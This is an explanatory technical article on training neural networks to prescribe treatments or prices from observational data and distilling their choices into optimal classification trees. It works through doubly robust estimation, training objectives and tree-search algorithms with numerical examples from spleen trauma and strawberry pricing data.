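# Distilling neural prescription policies into optimal classification trees

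## The problem: choosing treatments from past records with a rule people can read

Prescriptive analytics uses past data to recommend actions, such as which treatment a patient should get or which price a shop should offer a household. It produces a prescription policy, a rule that assigns each person a treatment, dose or price based on recorded features such as age, blood pressure or income. Predictive models, by contrast, mostly sort patients into risk categories, as *Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma* (2025) explains, and someone still has to decide what to do about the risk.

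Neural networks can learn prescription policies, but the reasons for their choices are hard to see. A network passes a patient's features through layers of weighted sums, and a surgeon cannot tell from the weights why it recommends removing one patient's spleen but not another's. One remedy is to fit a small decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, to the network's choices. Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou (2025), in *Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning*, did this for several medical datasets and one from a grocery retailer, and called the results mirrored trees.

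The spleen dataset holds 35,954 records of patients with blunt injuries to the spleen. Doctors choose among observation, splenectomy (removing the spleen) and angioembolization (blocking the bleeding artery from the inside). The outcome is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient lives. Splenectomy is the usual choice for patients whose circulation is unstable, and angioembolization is mainly for stable patients with severe injuries, but the boundary between the two is unsettled. A policy would set that boundary using features such as injury grade, coma score and blood pressure.

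The grocery dataset covers 97,295 shopping trips by households that had bought strawberries at least once. The treatment is the price of strawberries, which ranges from $2 to $5 in steps of 50 cents. (That makes seven prices, though the paper's appendix gives six.) The outcome is whether the household buys strawberries. The policy here should maximize revenue, which is the price if the household buys and zero otherwise. The features include income, age and home ownership.

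### One outcome per person

Both datasets are observational, meaning that they consist of past records of features, treatment and outcome in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. Each record contains only the outcome that followed the treatment given. The outcome the same patient would have had under another treatment, called a counterfactual outcome, can never be observed. With three possible treatments, the 35,954 spleen records have 107,862 possible outcomes, and only a third of them were observed. Adding more patients would not change that fraction.

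Comparing the death rates of patients who had each treatment is an unreliable way to choose between treatments, because sicker patients may be more likely to get the more aggressive one, as Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) point out in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*. For example, in *Outcomes of Isolated Severe Blunt Splenic Injury* (2025), a cohort study, doctors began with observation for 59.7% of patients and operated more often on those with unstable vital signs. A raw comparison would attribute the effects of the injuries that led to surgery to the surgery itself.

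A randomised trial avoids this, but trials are often unethical, impractical or too slow, as Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*. A trial large enough to show how dozens of features jointly change the response to treatment may not be feasible. In *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke*, Giles, Foulon and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100 million simulations built on 4,119 brain scans of real strokes. They found that complex models fitted to non-random treatment data prescribed more accurately than simple models fitted to randomised data. They designed the simulations so that patients' responses depended on the detailed anatomy of the stroke, which should favour complex models, so the result supports such models only where real patients' responses depend on similarly intricate differences.

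Anyone who fills in the missing outcomes from observational data relies on three assumptions.

No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same recorded features, the treatment each person received is unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. The assumption fails if surgeons also acted on something not in the record, such as how a patient looked at the bedside. Nobody can test it from the data, and Jo and colleagues concede that it may hold only approximately.

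Every treatment must also be possible for everyone. Statisticians call this overlap or positivity, and Zhou and colleagues require each treatment to have at least some fixed probability above zero, whatever a person's features. This assumption can be checked against the records, and *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three assumptions that can. It is hard to meet in the spleen data. If surgeons nearly always operate on patients in collapse, there are hardly any comparable patients whom doctors only observed, so an estimate for observation has to extrapolate from people who were much less ill.

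Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one that the recorded treatment would produce. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (2025) specifies that one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome, and that variations in how staff deliver a treatment must not matter. The recorded treatment must also be correct, which is less certain in the strawberry pricing example than in the spleen example. When a household bought no strawberries, the data contained no price for that trip, so Bertsimas and colleagues filled in the most common price from a recent earlier day. If that price is wrong, the household's decision not to buy is attributed to a price it never saw.

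### Filling in the outcome matrix

Under these assumptions, an analyst can estimate the missing outcomes and build a table called the outcome matrix, or the rewards matrix in some papers. It has a row for each person and a column for each treatment, and the entry Γ(i,t) is the estimated outcome of giving treatment t to person i. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020) show that finding a policy then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem of choosing one column for each row, using only the person's features, so that the chosen entries have the best total.

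The direct method fills the table with predictions. For a choice among distinct treatments, the analyst trains a separate model on the people who received each one, then applies every model to every person. For prices or doses, the analyst trains a single model with the price or dose as an input and uses it to predict the outcome at each candidate value. In the strawberry case, the model predicts the probability of purchase, which is multiplied by the price to get expected revenue. A household with a 0.40 chance of buying at $2.50 brings in $1.00 on average. If its chance of buying at $5.00 is 0.25, the higher price is better because it brings in $1.25 on average.

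Bertsimas and colleagues used the direct method for strawberries because they saw no strong correlation between the price and the households' features. That's a fair reason to think the recorded features had little influence on the price, but it doesn't rule out influences outside the household data. If strawberries are cheap in the same weeks that people most want them, the model will attribute seasonal demand to the low price.

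In a hospital the direct method is riskier. The model that predicts outcomes after splenectomy is fitted to patients who had one, who tend to be the sickest, but must then make predictions for everyone else. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that the model is also fitted without reference to the policy it will later help to evaluate, so it may be accurate mainly for combinations of patient and treatment that the policy would never produce.

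Their alternative, the doubly robust estimate, starts from the same predictions and corrects them with the probability of treatment. The analyst first trains a model of how likely each person was to receive each treatment, then the outcome models as before, and then combines the two. Write ŷ for the predicted outcome, y for the observed one and p for the estimated probability that the person would get the treatment in question. The entry is:

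Γ = ŷ + (y − ŷ) / p, for the treatment the person received

Γ = ŷ, for every other treatment

The estimate starts from the prediction and corrects it with the one outcome observed in each row. Dividing by p gives more weight to a person who got an unlikely treatment, so that this person stands in for all the similar people who didn't get it. To keep a person's own outcome from leaking into that person's estimates, Zhou and colleagues split the records into several parts and make the estimates for each part with models trained on the others.

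Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death under angioembolization is 0.30, and a quarter of similar patients get the procedure. If this patient got it and died, the entry is 0.30 + (1 − 0.30) / 0.25 = 0.30 + 2.80 = 3.10. If the patient got it and lived, the entry is 0.30 − 0.30 / 0.25 = −0.90. Neither entry can be a risk of death, because a risk must be between 0 and 1.

These entries are meaningful only when averaged over many patients. In a large group with exactly these features, three quarters got some other treatment, and their entries for angioembolization stay at 0.30. If the prediction is right, 30% of the quarter who got angioembolization have an entry of 3.10 and 70% have −0.90, which also averages 0.30. The whole group therefore averages 0.30, the true risk.

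If the prediction is wrong and the true risk is 0.40, the treated quarter averages 0.4 × 3.10 + 0.6 × (−0.90) = 0.70, the others stay at 0.30, and the whole group averages 0.40. The correction removes the prediction error because the treatment probability is right. If that probability is also wrong, and the analyst uses 0.50 when the truth is 0.25, the group average is 0.35 and the correction removes only half the error. When the prediction is correct, the same wrong probability does not bias the average. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right. Dudík and colleagues prove the general result that the bias of the estimate is the average product of the two models' errors.

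The entries can be noisy even when the treatment probabilities are right. One term in the variance multiplies the squared prediction error by (1 − p) / p, where p is the treatment probability. This factor is 3 when p is 0.25 and 99 when p is 0.01, so weak overlap can make the entries much noisier. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 who had a 1% chance of getting a treatment, got it and died contributes an entry of 70.30. Bertsimas and colleagues write that such entries "lack natural meaning", which is why they compare the estimated outcome of a prescribed treatment with the estimated outcome of the treatment actually given, rather than with the patient's actual outcome.

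A four-patient example from a lecture at MIT is better behaved. Lower is better:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Patient 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Patient 3 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Patient 4 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Treatment 2 is best for patients 1, 2 and 4, and treatment 3 is best for patient 3. A policy that assigns each patient the best treatment gets a total of 1.86, or 0.465 per patient. Giving everyone the same treatment raises the total to 2.18, 1.95 or 1.93, depending on the treatment.

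### How a tree prescribes

A decision tree assigns treatments through a series of tests. Each person starts at the top, where the tree tests one feature, and goes left or right depending on the result. More tests may follow before the person reaches a leaf, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same treatment. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path, so a tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves and one of depth 5 has at most 32.

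A tree with no questions is a single leaf, so it gives all four patients the same treatment. The best choice is treatment 3, with a total of 1.93. One question that separates patient 3 from the others would lower the total to 1.86. Patient 3 would still get treatment 3, while the other three would get treatment 2, which totals 1.56 for them, compared with 1.80 for treatment 1 and 1.63 for treatment 3. Whether such a question exists depends on the features. If patients 3 and 4 have identical records, neither a tree of any depth nor a network can treat them differently.

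*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026) presents a policy for 2,415 patients that a doctor could memorise. The policy is a depth-2 tree, fitted to doubly robust estimates, for choosing drugs that raise blood pressure. The tree first splits patients by their peak dose over the previous six hours, measured in norepinephrine equivalents. If that dose was at most 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute, patients aged 60 or under stay on norepinephrine alone and older patients also get epinephrine. If it was higher, patients with a mean arterial pressure of 57 or below get vasopressin added, and the rest get epinephrine.

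A tree that is easy to read isn't necessarily a good one. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* estimated mortality on held-out records at 37.89% under its tree, against 47.31% under the clinicians' own decisions. But giving every patient the same one of the three strategies did about as well as the tree, at 37.01%. On the records used to fit the tree, its estimated mortality was 27.87%. One would expect such a ten-point gap if the tree had partly fitted the noise in entries like 3.10.

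There are still good reasons to want a rule this short. Amram and colleagues argue that readability matters more for prescribing than for predicting, because a prescription leads directly to an action, often with serious consequences. People can inspect a tree, spot a rule that makes no medical sense and correct it. Zhou and colleagues mention that many institutions also need simple rules because staff have to carry them out and auditors have to check them.

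### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation means training a simple model, the student, to copy a complex one, the teacher. Here the teacher is a neural network trained to make the estimated outcomes of its prescriptions as good as possible on average, and the student is a decision tree. The tree-fitting algorithm takes each patient's features and the network's prescription for that patient, and looks for a small tree that gives the same prescriptions. It doesn't use the outcome matrix, so the matrix and any errors in it affect the tree only through the network.

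The result is a set of rules like those in the septic shock tree. Bertsimas and colleagues describe one path through their tree for type 2 diabetes, where the key measurement is hemoglobin A1C, an indicator of long-term blood sugar. If a patient's average A1C before the prescription is below 8.582, the patient has made at least four visits, and a past A1C reading is below 9.15, the tree prescribes one unit of metformin, with no insulin and no other oral drugs.

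A hospital could use such a tree in two ways. It could replace the network with the tree, in which case the network only served to find a good tree. Or it could keep using the network and give doctors the tree to explain how the network prescribes. Bertsimas and colleagues intend both uses. They evaluate the tree's prescriptions alongside the network's, and they describe a tree for choosing artificial heart valves as an insight into the network's prescriptions.

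Jo and colleagues prefer models that are readable in themselves to black boxes with explanations added afterwards. This preference counts against using a tree to explain a network, but not obviously against using a tree to replace one, since the replacement is itself a readable model even though it was distilled from a network. When the tree and network disagree about a patient, a tree used as the replacement gives the treatment that doctors can read off it, whereas a tree used as an explanation shows them a different treatment from the one the patient gets.

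## How the neural policy is trained

The tree copies a network that has the same structure as an image classifier but chooses among treatments instead of image categories. An image classifier trains on correct labels, but nobody knows the correct treatment for a patient with a damaged spleen. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore train their network, which they call a prescriptive neural network, on the outcome matrix.

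### From features to a prescription

The network accepts only numbers as input. Bertsimas and colleagues rescale numerical features such as blood pressure to between 0 and 1. They give each category of a feature such as marital status its own yes-or-no column, and they number ordered categories in sequence. The tree later receives the original values, so its splits can use thresholds such as an A1C of 8.582.

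The network consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight a, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function h:

output = h(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. (With one common choice of h, called ReLU, it is possible to convert the network exactly into a tree, though not usually a small one.) The last layer has one unit per treatment, so the spleen network has three. Each of these units produces a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

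probability of treatment t = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Scores of 0, 1.10 and 0, for example, have exponentials of about 1, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The network prescribes the treatment with the highest probability, here treatment 2. The probabilities make training possible, but the network does not use them to assign treatments at random.

### An objective with a slope

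Bertsimas and colleagues start from the exact objective of Amram and colleagues, the lowest total of chosen entries in the outcome matrix. If τ(xᵢ) is the treatment that the policy prescribes for person i, the task is to

minimise Σᵢ Γ(i, τ(xᵢ))

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The computer works out how the objective would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats.

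That doesn't work here, because the total depends only on which treatment has the highest probability. In the four-patient example, the best option for patient 3 is treatment 3, but suppose the network currently gives treatment 2 the highest probability. A small change in the weights raises the probability of treatment 3 from 0.20 to 0.24. Treatment 2 is still ahead, so the prescription and the total stay the same. The slope is zero, so the computer can't detect that the change was an improvement. When treatment 3 finally overtakes treatment 2, the total drops by 0.09 in a single jump, where the slope is undefined.

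The softened objective replaces the entry for the prescribed treatment with an average of all the person's entries, weighted by the probabilities:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ P(τ(xᵢ) = t) · Γ(i,t)

Suppose that partway through training the network gives the four patients these probabilities:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 | Weighted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.778 |
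| Patient 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.386 |
| Patient 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.370 |
| Patient 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.451 |

Patient 3's weighted outcome is 0.2 × 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.370. The weighted outcomes of all four patients add up to 1.985, or 0.496 per patient, while the best possible total is 1.86. If training stopped here, the network would prescribe treatment 2 for everyone, for a total of 1.95.

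Small changes in the scores now change the weighted outcome. The slope of a person's weighted outcome with respect to one treatment's score is p × (Γ − weighted outcome), where p is that treatment's probability. For patient 3, the slopes are 0.002, 0.012 and −0.014. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope, so it raises the score of treatment 3, lowers that of treatment 2 and barely changes that of treatment 1. If we could change patient 3's scores alone, a step of ten times the slope would raise the probability of treatment 3 from 0.20 to 0.24. The same change did not affect the exact objective, but it lowers the weighted outcome from 0.370 to 0.366.

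The softened objective is linear in each person's probabilities. For patient 3 it is 0.38p₁ + 0.39p₂ + 0.30p₃, so moving 0.1 of probability from treatment 2 to treatment 3 saves 0.009, whether treatment 3 started at 0.2 or at 0.8. There is never a point at which it pays to stop. A network free to set everyone's probabilities separately would put all the weight on each person's lowest entry and approach the total of 1.86, so in that case softening the objective doesn't change which policy is best. (Softmax never quite reaches 1, but it can get as close as the scores allow.)

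A real network can't choose each patient's treatment independently, because it uses the same weights for every patient. If patients 3 and 4 had identical records, only the sum of their entries for each treatment would matter. The sums are 0.91, 0.83 and 0.75 for treatments 1, 2 and 3, so training would push the network towards treatment 3 for both patients, even though treatment 2 is better for patient 4 by 0.01.

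### Where training can go wrong

A slope doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy. Suppose the network has become nearly certain of the wrong treatment for patient 3, with a probability of 0.98 for treatment 2 and 0.01 for each of the others. The slope for treatment 3 is then about −0.0009, roughly a sixteenth of its earlier size, so the mistake takes far longer to correct. This problem is known as softmax saturation, and according to *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), it can make training arbitrarily slow from a bad starting point.

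Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, prove that linear objectives of this kind can also have many poor local optima, where every small change makes the policy worse although a much better one exists. The number of these optima can grow exponentially with the number of options. The paper focuses mainly on recommendation systems that choose among 60,000 to a million items, so its result gives little reason for concern when choosing among three treatments for a spleen.

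But one of their illustrations has only three options, and its objective still consists of flat regions on either side of a narrow, very steep band. Past decisions in that example had favoured one option 99.5% of the time, and the estimate divided outcomes by probabilities as small as 0.002. Doubly robust estimates also divide by such probabilities, so weak overlap could make the network harder to train as well as making the matrix noisier.

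The noise also affects what the network learns from each patient. For the patient whose entry for angioembolization is 3.10 after a death or −0.90 after survival, suppose the other two entries are 0.30 and all three probabilities start equal. The slope for angioembolization is then 0.62 if the patient died and −0.27 if the patient lived, so training pushes the network hard away from the treatment after a death and hard towards it after survival. For patient 3, with equal probabilities, the slope for the best treatment would be only −0.019.

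These large updates average out across similar patients as long as the network gives those patients similar outputs. But a flexible network can learn to distinguish them and fit the noise in each patient's data.

### Clinical notes and doses

Two of the medical datasets include free text. One covers 2,127 patients who needed an artificial aortic valve, and the policy chooses between two valve models to reduce the risk of needing a pacemaker. The other covers 722 patients with liver injuries, and the policy chooses whether to operate. Clinical Longformer, a pretrained language model, turns each patient's text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text's content.

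Standard BERT-type language models read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Li, Wehbe and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird*, note that longer texts have to be cut off or split into chunks. That would affect most hospital notes. *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025) found that 28,266 of 33,660 physician notes in a large hospital database were above the limit. Longformer handles up to 4,096 tokens by relating most tokens only to their neighbours and a few selected tokens to the whole text.

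Bertsimas and colleagues then reduce the 768 numbers to 32 with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of those numbers that vary most between patients. This makes sense for the liver data, where only about 300 patients remain to fit the network after the test and validation sets are removed. But the combinations that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that matter for treatment.

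The network takes the 32 numbers as inputs along with the other features, and the tree can split on them too. The published heart valve tree splits on one of them, and the liver tree splits on two. A surgeon can't tell what those splits mean, so Bertsimas and colleagues claim only partial interpretability for these trees.

Prices and doses need a different adjustment. The network has one output per option, but there are infinitely many possible values, so the analyst picks a finite set of candidates. In tests on artificial data, Amram and colleagues replaced a dose range from −4 to 4 with ten evenly spaced doses, about 0.9 apart. For two drugs they used six values each, giving 36 combinations. Three drugs with six values each would need 216 outputs. The network treats the candidates as separate categories, so the closeness of $4.50 to $5.00 is reflected only to the extent that the two prices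 have similar estimated outcomes.

The shares of options that Bertsimas and colleagues report for diabetes are consistent with 13 combinations of insulin, metformin and other oral drugs, of which the average network prescribed only about two. The grocery shares are consistent with six candidate prices, not seven, and the average network used about three. The objective does not reward a network for using more of the options.

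### Tuning and stopping

Half of each dataset is used for training and half for testing. The test half is unusually large because its outcomes are estimated separately, and reliable estimates require enough records. Bertsimas and colleagues typically set aside 15% of the training half as a validation set, which is not used to adjust the weights. For the spleen data, that leaves about 15,300 patients for fitting and 2,700 for validation.

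The validation set is used to choose the settings that gradient descent can't learn: the number of layers, the number of units in each, the number of records processed before each update, the size of the updates, and the strength of the penalty on large weights. More layers did not necessarily help, and a weaker penalty on large weights improved results.

The validation set is also used for early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss starts to fluctuate. If the objective keeps improving on the training records but no longer on the validation records, the network has probably begun to fit noise. Early stopping does not protect against errors that both sets share. Unmeasured confounding, for example, biases the outcomes in both sets in the same way, so a policy that exploits the bias will look good on both.

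### How much the networks disagree

Training involves chance. The weights start at random values and the records arrive in random order, so two networks trained on the same data can prescribe differently. Bertsimas and colleagues divided each dataset at random five times and trained five networks on each division, which makes 25 networks per dataset. They then calculated the standard deviation of each person's 25 prescriptions, with the treatments coded as numbers, and averaged it over everyone. They did the same for policy trees, which learn directly from the outcome matrix:

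| Decision | Networks | Policy trees |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Strawberry price | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Spleen treatment | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Aortic balloon for bleeding (yes or no) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Heart valve, with notes | 0.42 | not reported |
| Liver surgery, with notes | 0.32 | not reported |

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that the networks are about as consistent as other methods. But the rows aren't comparable with one another, because price and valve choice are on different scales. For a choice between two options, the standard deviation can't go much above 0.5, which is what an even split would produce. The valve figure of 0.42 would result if, for every patient, six of the 25 networks chose one valve and 19 chose the other, which is a lot of disagreement about a device that stays in the patient's heart. The balloon networks were much more consistent. When one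 network out of 25 differs from the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.2, so an average of 0.07 means that all 25 agreed for at least 65% of patients.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. In the 2026 journal version, Bertsimas and colleagues report different main results for the valve and liver data, so the amount of disagreement on those datasets may have changed too.

Disagreement between the networks does not always matter much. Treatments 2 and 3 differ by only 0.01 for patient 4, so a network that picks the wrong one does almost as well. But each mirrored tree copies one network, so where the 25 networks disagree, what the tree learns depends partly on chance.

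### What the tree receives

The classification tree is trained on one label per person, the treatment that the trained network prescribes. If training has changed the network's prescription for patient 3 to treatment 3, the four patients' labels are 2, 2, 3 and 2. The tree's training does not use the network's probabilities or the outcome matrix.

A patient with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 therefore gets the same label as one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. This loses some information about how clear the choice was, but the probabilities are only a rough guide to that. Because the objective is linear, long enough training can push a probability close to 1 even when the best treatment is only slightly better than the next. A value of 0.98 depends partly on when training stopped, and it doesn't mean a 98% chance that the treatment is right.

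Losing the outcome differences is more serious. If the tree gives patient 3 treatment 2 instead of treatment 3, the estimated outcome worsens by 0.09, but if it gives patient 4 treatment 3 instead of treatment 2, the estimated outcome worsens by only 0.01. The labels don't include these differences, so the algorithm counts each error as one misclassified patient.

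## How the tree is fitted to the network's choices

Once every person has a label, fitting the tree is a classification problem. The network gives identical records the same prescription, so a large enough tree could match it on every training record. In most classification data, people with identical records can have different labels, and then no model can get everyone right. Any disagreement between the tree and the network on the training records comes from the limits on the tree's size, or from a search that missed a better tree.

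Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) set out the problem in *Optimal Classification Trees*. The aim is to

minimise (errors / baseline errors) + α × (number of splits)

Here an error is a person for whom the tree and the network prescribe different treatments. The baseline errors are those of a tree with no splits, which gives everyone the network's most common prescription. The penalty α sets how much each extra split must improve the agreement to be added to the tree. The tree can also be at most D splits deep, and every leaf must hold a minimum number of people.

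The four patients from the earlier example have the labels 2, 2, 3 and 2. A tree with no splits makes one error, so its objective is 1. A single question that isolates patient 3 removes the error but adds α, so it lowers the objective if α is below 1. If each leaf must hold at least two patients, the tree can't isolate patient 3, and no single question removes the error.

### An interaction that a greedy tree misses

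The traditional way to fit a tree is greedy. The algorithm picks the question that most improves the tree immediately, splits the people by their answers, and repeats this within each group. It never changes an earlier question.

Suppose a network sets strawberry prices for 400 invented households, 100 of each kind:

| Household | Network's price | Married | Unmarried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner, over 45 | $2.00 | 40 | 60 |
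| Homeowner, 45 or under | $5.00 | 60 | 40 |
| Renter, over 45 | $5.00 | 60 | 40 |
| Renter, 45 or under | $2.00 | 40 | 60 |

A tree with no questions misclassifies 200 households. Asking about home ownership doesn't help, because half of the homeowners and half of the renters get each price. Asking about age doesn't help either. Asking about marriage reduces the errors to 160, since 120 of the 200 married households get the high price and 120 of the 200 unmarried ones get the low price. A greedy algorithm therefore starts by asking about marriage.

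The greedy method then finds no second split that reduces the errors. Among married households, 60% of homeowners and 60% of renters get the high price, as do 60% of each age group. A greedy tree of depth 2 therefore still misclassifies 160 households. But a tree that splits on home ownership and then age classifies every household correctly with three splits, one at the top and one on each side. The objective is 3α for this tree and 0.8 + α for the greedy one, so the larger tree is better whenever α is below 0.4.

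The greedy tree could reach full agreement at depth 3 if it kept adding splits that brought no immediate gain, but it would need seven splits instead of three.

The effects of features seldom cancel out this exactly in real data. But a neural network's layers combine features, so its prescriptions may well depend on interactions between them. A tree grown greedily to copy the network can miss interactions between features that each show little effect on their own.

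### Writing the tree as equations

To choose all the questions jointly, Bertsimas and Dunn wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program starts from a full tree of depth D, with 2^D − 1 places for questions and 2^D leaves. A solver decides which places to use and how. For n people, p features and K treatments, the main variables are:

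| Variable | Meaning | How many |
|---|---|---|
| dₘ | 1 if the tree asks a question at place m | 2^D − 1 |
| aⱼₘ | 1 if that question is about feature j | p × (2^D − 1) |
| bₘ | the threshold of that question | 2^D − 1 |
| zᵢₜ | 1 if person i ends in leaf t | n × 2^D |
| cₖₜ | 1 if leaf t prescribes treatment k | K × 2^D |

Some constraints keep the tree well formed. Every question concerns exactly one feature, every person ends in exactly one leaf, and a place can hold a question only if the place above it does. (Letting a question use a weighted sum of features gives the version with oblique splits.)

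Other constraints make sure that people end up where their answers lead. Scale all features to between 0 and 1, and let x be person i's value for the feature at place m. If leaf t lies on the right-hand side of that question, then

x ≥ bₘ − (1 − zᵢₜ)

If person i is in leaf t, z is 1 and the value must reach the threshold. Otherwise, z is 0, the right-hand side is at most 0, and the inequality holds automatically. Left turns have a mirror-image constraint.

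The errors in leaf t satisfy a similar inequality for every treatment k:

errorsₜ ≥ (people in leaf t) − (people in leaf t with label k) − n(1 − cₖₜ)

If the leaf prescribes treatment k, the last term is zero and everyone with another label counts as an error. For treatments the leaf doesn't prescribe, subtracting n ensures that the inequality has no effect.

The zᵢₜ variables make the program large. Fitting a tree of depth 7, which has 128 leaves, to the 15,300 spleen patients available requires nearly 2 million of them. Each one needs a constraint for every question above its leaf, which makes about 13.7 million constraints in total. Doubling the number of patients or adding one level of depth would double the number of variables.

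The constraints are also loose. A solver usually begins by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives a quick lower bound on the number of errors. With a threshold of 0.5, the routing inequalities then allow roughly half of every patient to go left and half to go right, whatever the patient's features. The resulting bound is at or near zero, which rules out almost no candidate trees, so the solver has to work through many cases.

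### Why the problem is hard

van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, note that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the size of the data would also solve a large family of famously difficult problems, and nobody knows of one.

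An example shows why finding the smallest tree that agrees with the network on every patient is NP-hard. Suppose the network prescribes observation for one patient, who has none of 50 possible complications, and surgery for all the others, who each have at least one. For each surgery patient, the questions on the observation patient's path must include at least one complication that the surgery patient has. Otherwise, the tree would give both patients the same prescription. The smallest tree therefore uses the smallest set of complications that includes at least one from each surgery patient. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is itself NP-hard.

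Shallow trees are easier, because an algorithm can exploit their structure. Once the top question has divided the patients, the best questions for the left side don't depend on those for the right. Dynamic programming uses this to break the problem into smaller ones. Write T(S, d) for the fewest errors that a tree of depth d can make on a group S:

T(S, 0) = the number of people in S without the group's most common label

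T(S, d) = the minimum over features f of T(S with f, d − 1) + T(S without f, d − 1)

For the 400 households at depth 2, the calculation gives marriage a score of 80 + 80 = 160 and home ownership a score of 0 + 0 = 0. A greedy algorithm gives home ownership a score of 200, because it counts the errors directly after the split rather than after the best follow-up questions.

The algorithm stores the answers to subproblems it has already solved and skips subproblems that can't beat the best tree so far, but the work still grows quickly with depth. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) gives an upper bound on the number of distinct paths the algorithm may have to consider. With 100 yes-or-no features, the bound is about 20,000 at depth 2, 1.3 million at depth 3, 64 million at depth 4 and 2.1 trillion at depth 7.

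Van der Linden and colleagues report that even the best mixed-integer programs often take several hours to fit trees no deeper than three on medium-sized datasets. Dynamic programming is faster by orders of magnitude. The mixed-integer approach was still slow when Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos (2025) proposed a new formulation in *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*.

Tu and Fan speed up dynamic programming by merging duplicate records. If the tree may use only a few features, many people have the same values for those features, and those who also share a label can be merged into one weighted record. This makes the search up to 121 times faster without changing which tree is best for those features. Merging should suit the strawberry data particularly well, because the roughly 48,600 shopping trips in the training half come from at most 2,500 households. If the network uses only household features,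 it prescribes the same price on every trip a household makes.

### The search used in practice

The mirrored trees that Bertsimas and colleagues publish have a maximum depth of 7, well beyond the depths that exact solvers handle comfortably. Bertsimas and Dunn developed a local search for trees of this size. According to *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), it takes a fraction of the time that an off-the-shelf solver would need. It works as follows:

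1. Build a starting tree with some randomness in its questions.
2. Visit the nodes in random order. At each one, keep the rest of the tree fixed and try every feature and threshold. Also try removing the question or, at a leaf, adding one. Keep the best change if it lowers the objective.
3. Repeat until no change at a single node helps.
4. Start again from another random tree, do this many times, and keep the best result.

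Whenever the tree's questions change, each leaf takes the most common label among the people who now reach it. Policy trees use the same search, but with trees scored by estimated outcomes instead of errors.

Suppose the starting tree for the 400 households splits on marriage at the top and on home ownership in both branches, and makes 160 errors. If the search visits the top split first, it tries age there while keeping the ownership splits below, and the errors fall to zero. A greedy algorithm could never make this change, because it chooses the top split before there are any splits below it.

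But the order of visits matters. If the search visits both lower questions first, it removes them, because neither reduces the errors and each adds a penalty of α. This leaves the greedy tree with its single question about marriage. Changing that question makes the tree worse, and adding another doesn't improve it, so the search stops at 160 errors. A search from a different random start can still find the perfect tree, which is why the algorithm uses many starts.

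Sujichantararat (2024), in *A Simulated Annealing Approach to Designing Optimal Decision Trees*, tries to escape such dead ends by sometimes accepting a change that makes the tree worse. In the household example, one such change would be enough. Adding a question about ownership on one side removes no errors and raises the penalty by α, but switching the top question to age then cuts the errors from 160 to 100, and a second question about ownership removes the rest. Sujichantararat reports that the method improves on local search alone, which suggests that local search misses better trees on real data.

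A standard way to set the size limits is to try several maximum depths and, for each, prune the tree step by step as α rises. The perfect household tree stays intact until α reaches one third, when the penalty for its three questions equals the penalty for the 200 errors they prevent. The analyst then picks the combination of depth and α with the lowest error on validation records, which for a mirrored tree means the least disagreement with the network.

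### What "optimal" means here

With an exact solver, "optimal" means that no other tree within the size limits and built from the splits available to the solver has a lower objective on the training records. Most dynamic programming methods need yes-or-no features, so the analyst has to turn a measurement such as A1C into a list of thresholds beforehand. If the list contains 8.5 and 9.0 but not 8.582, the solver can't return the diabetes tree's split at 8.582, even if that split would lower the objective.

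Tu and Fan's fastest method has a narrower guarantee. It works with a small set of candidate features, finds the best tree for them, and then revises the set. Each tree can be proven optimal for its own set, but the search isn't guaranteed to reach the set that yields the best tree overall.

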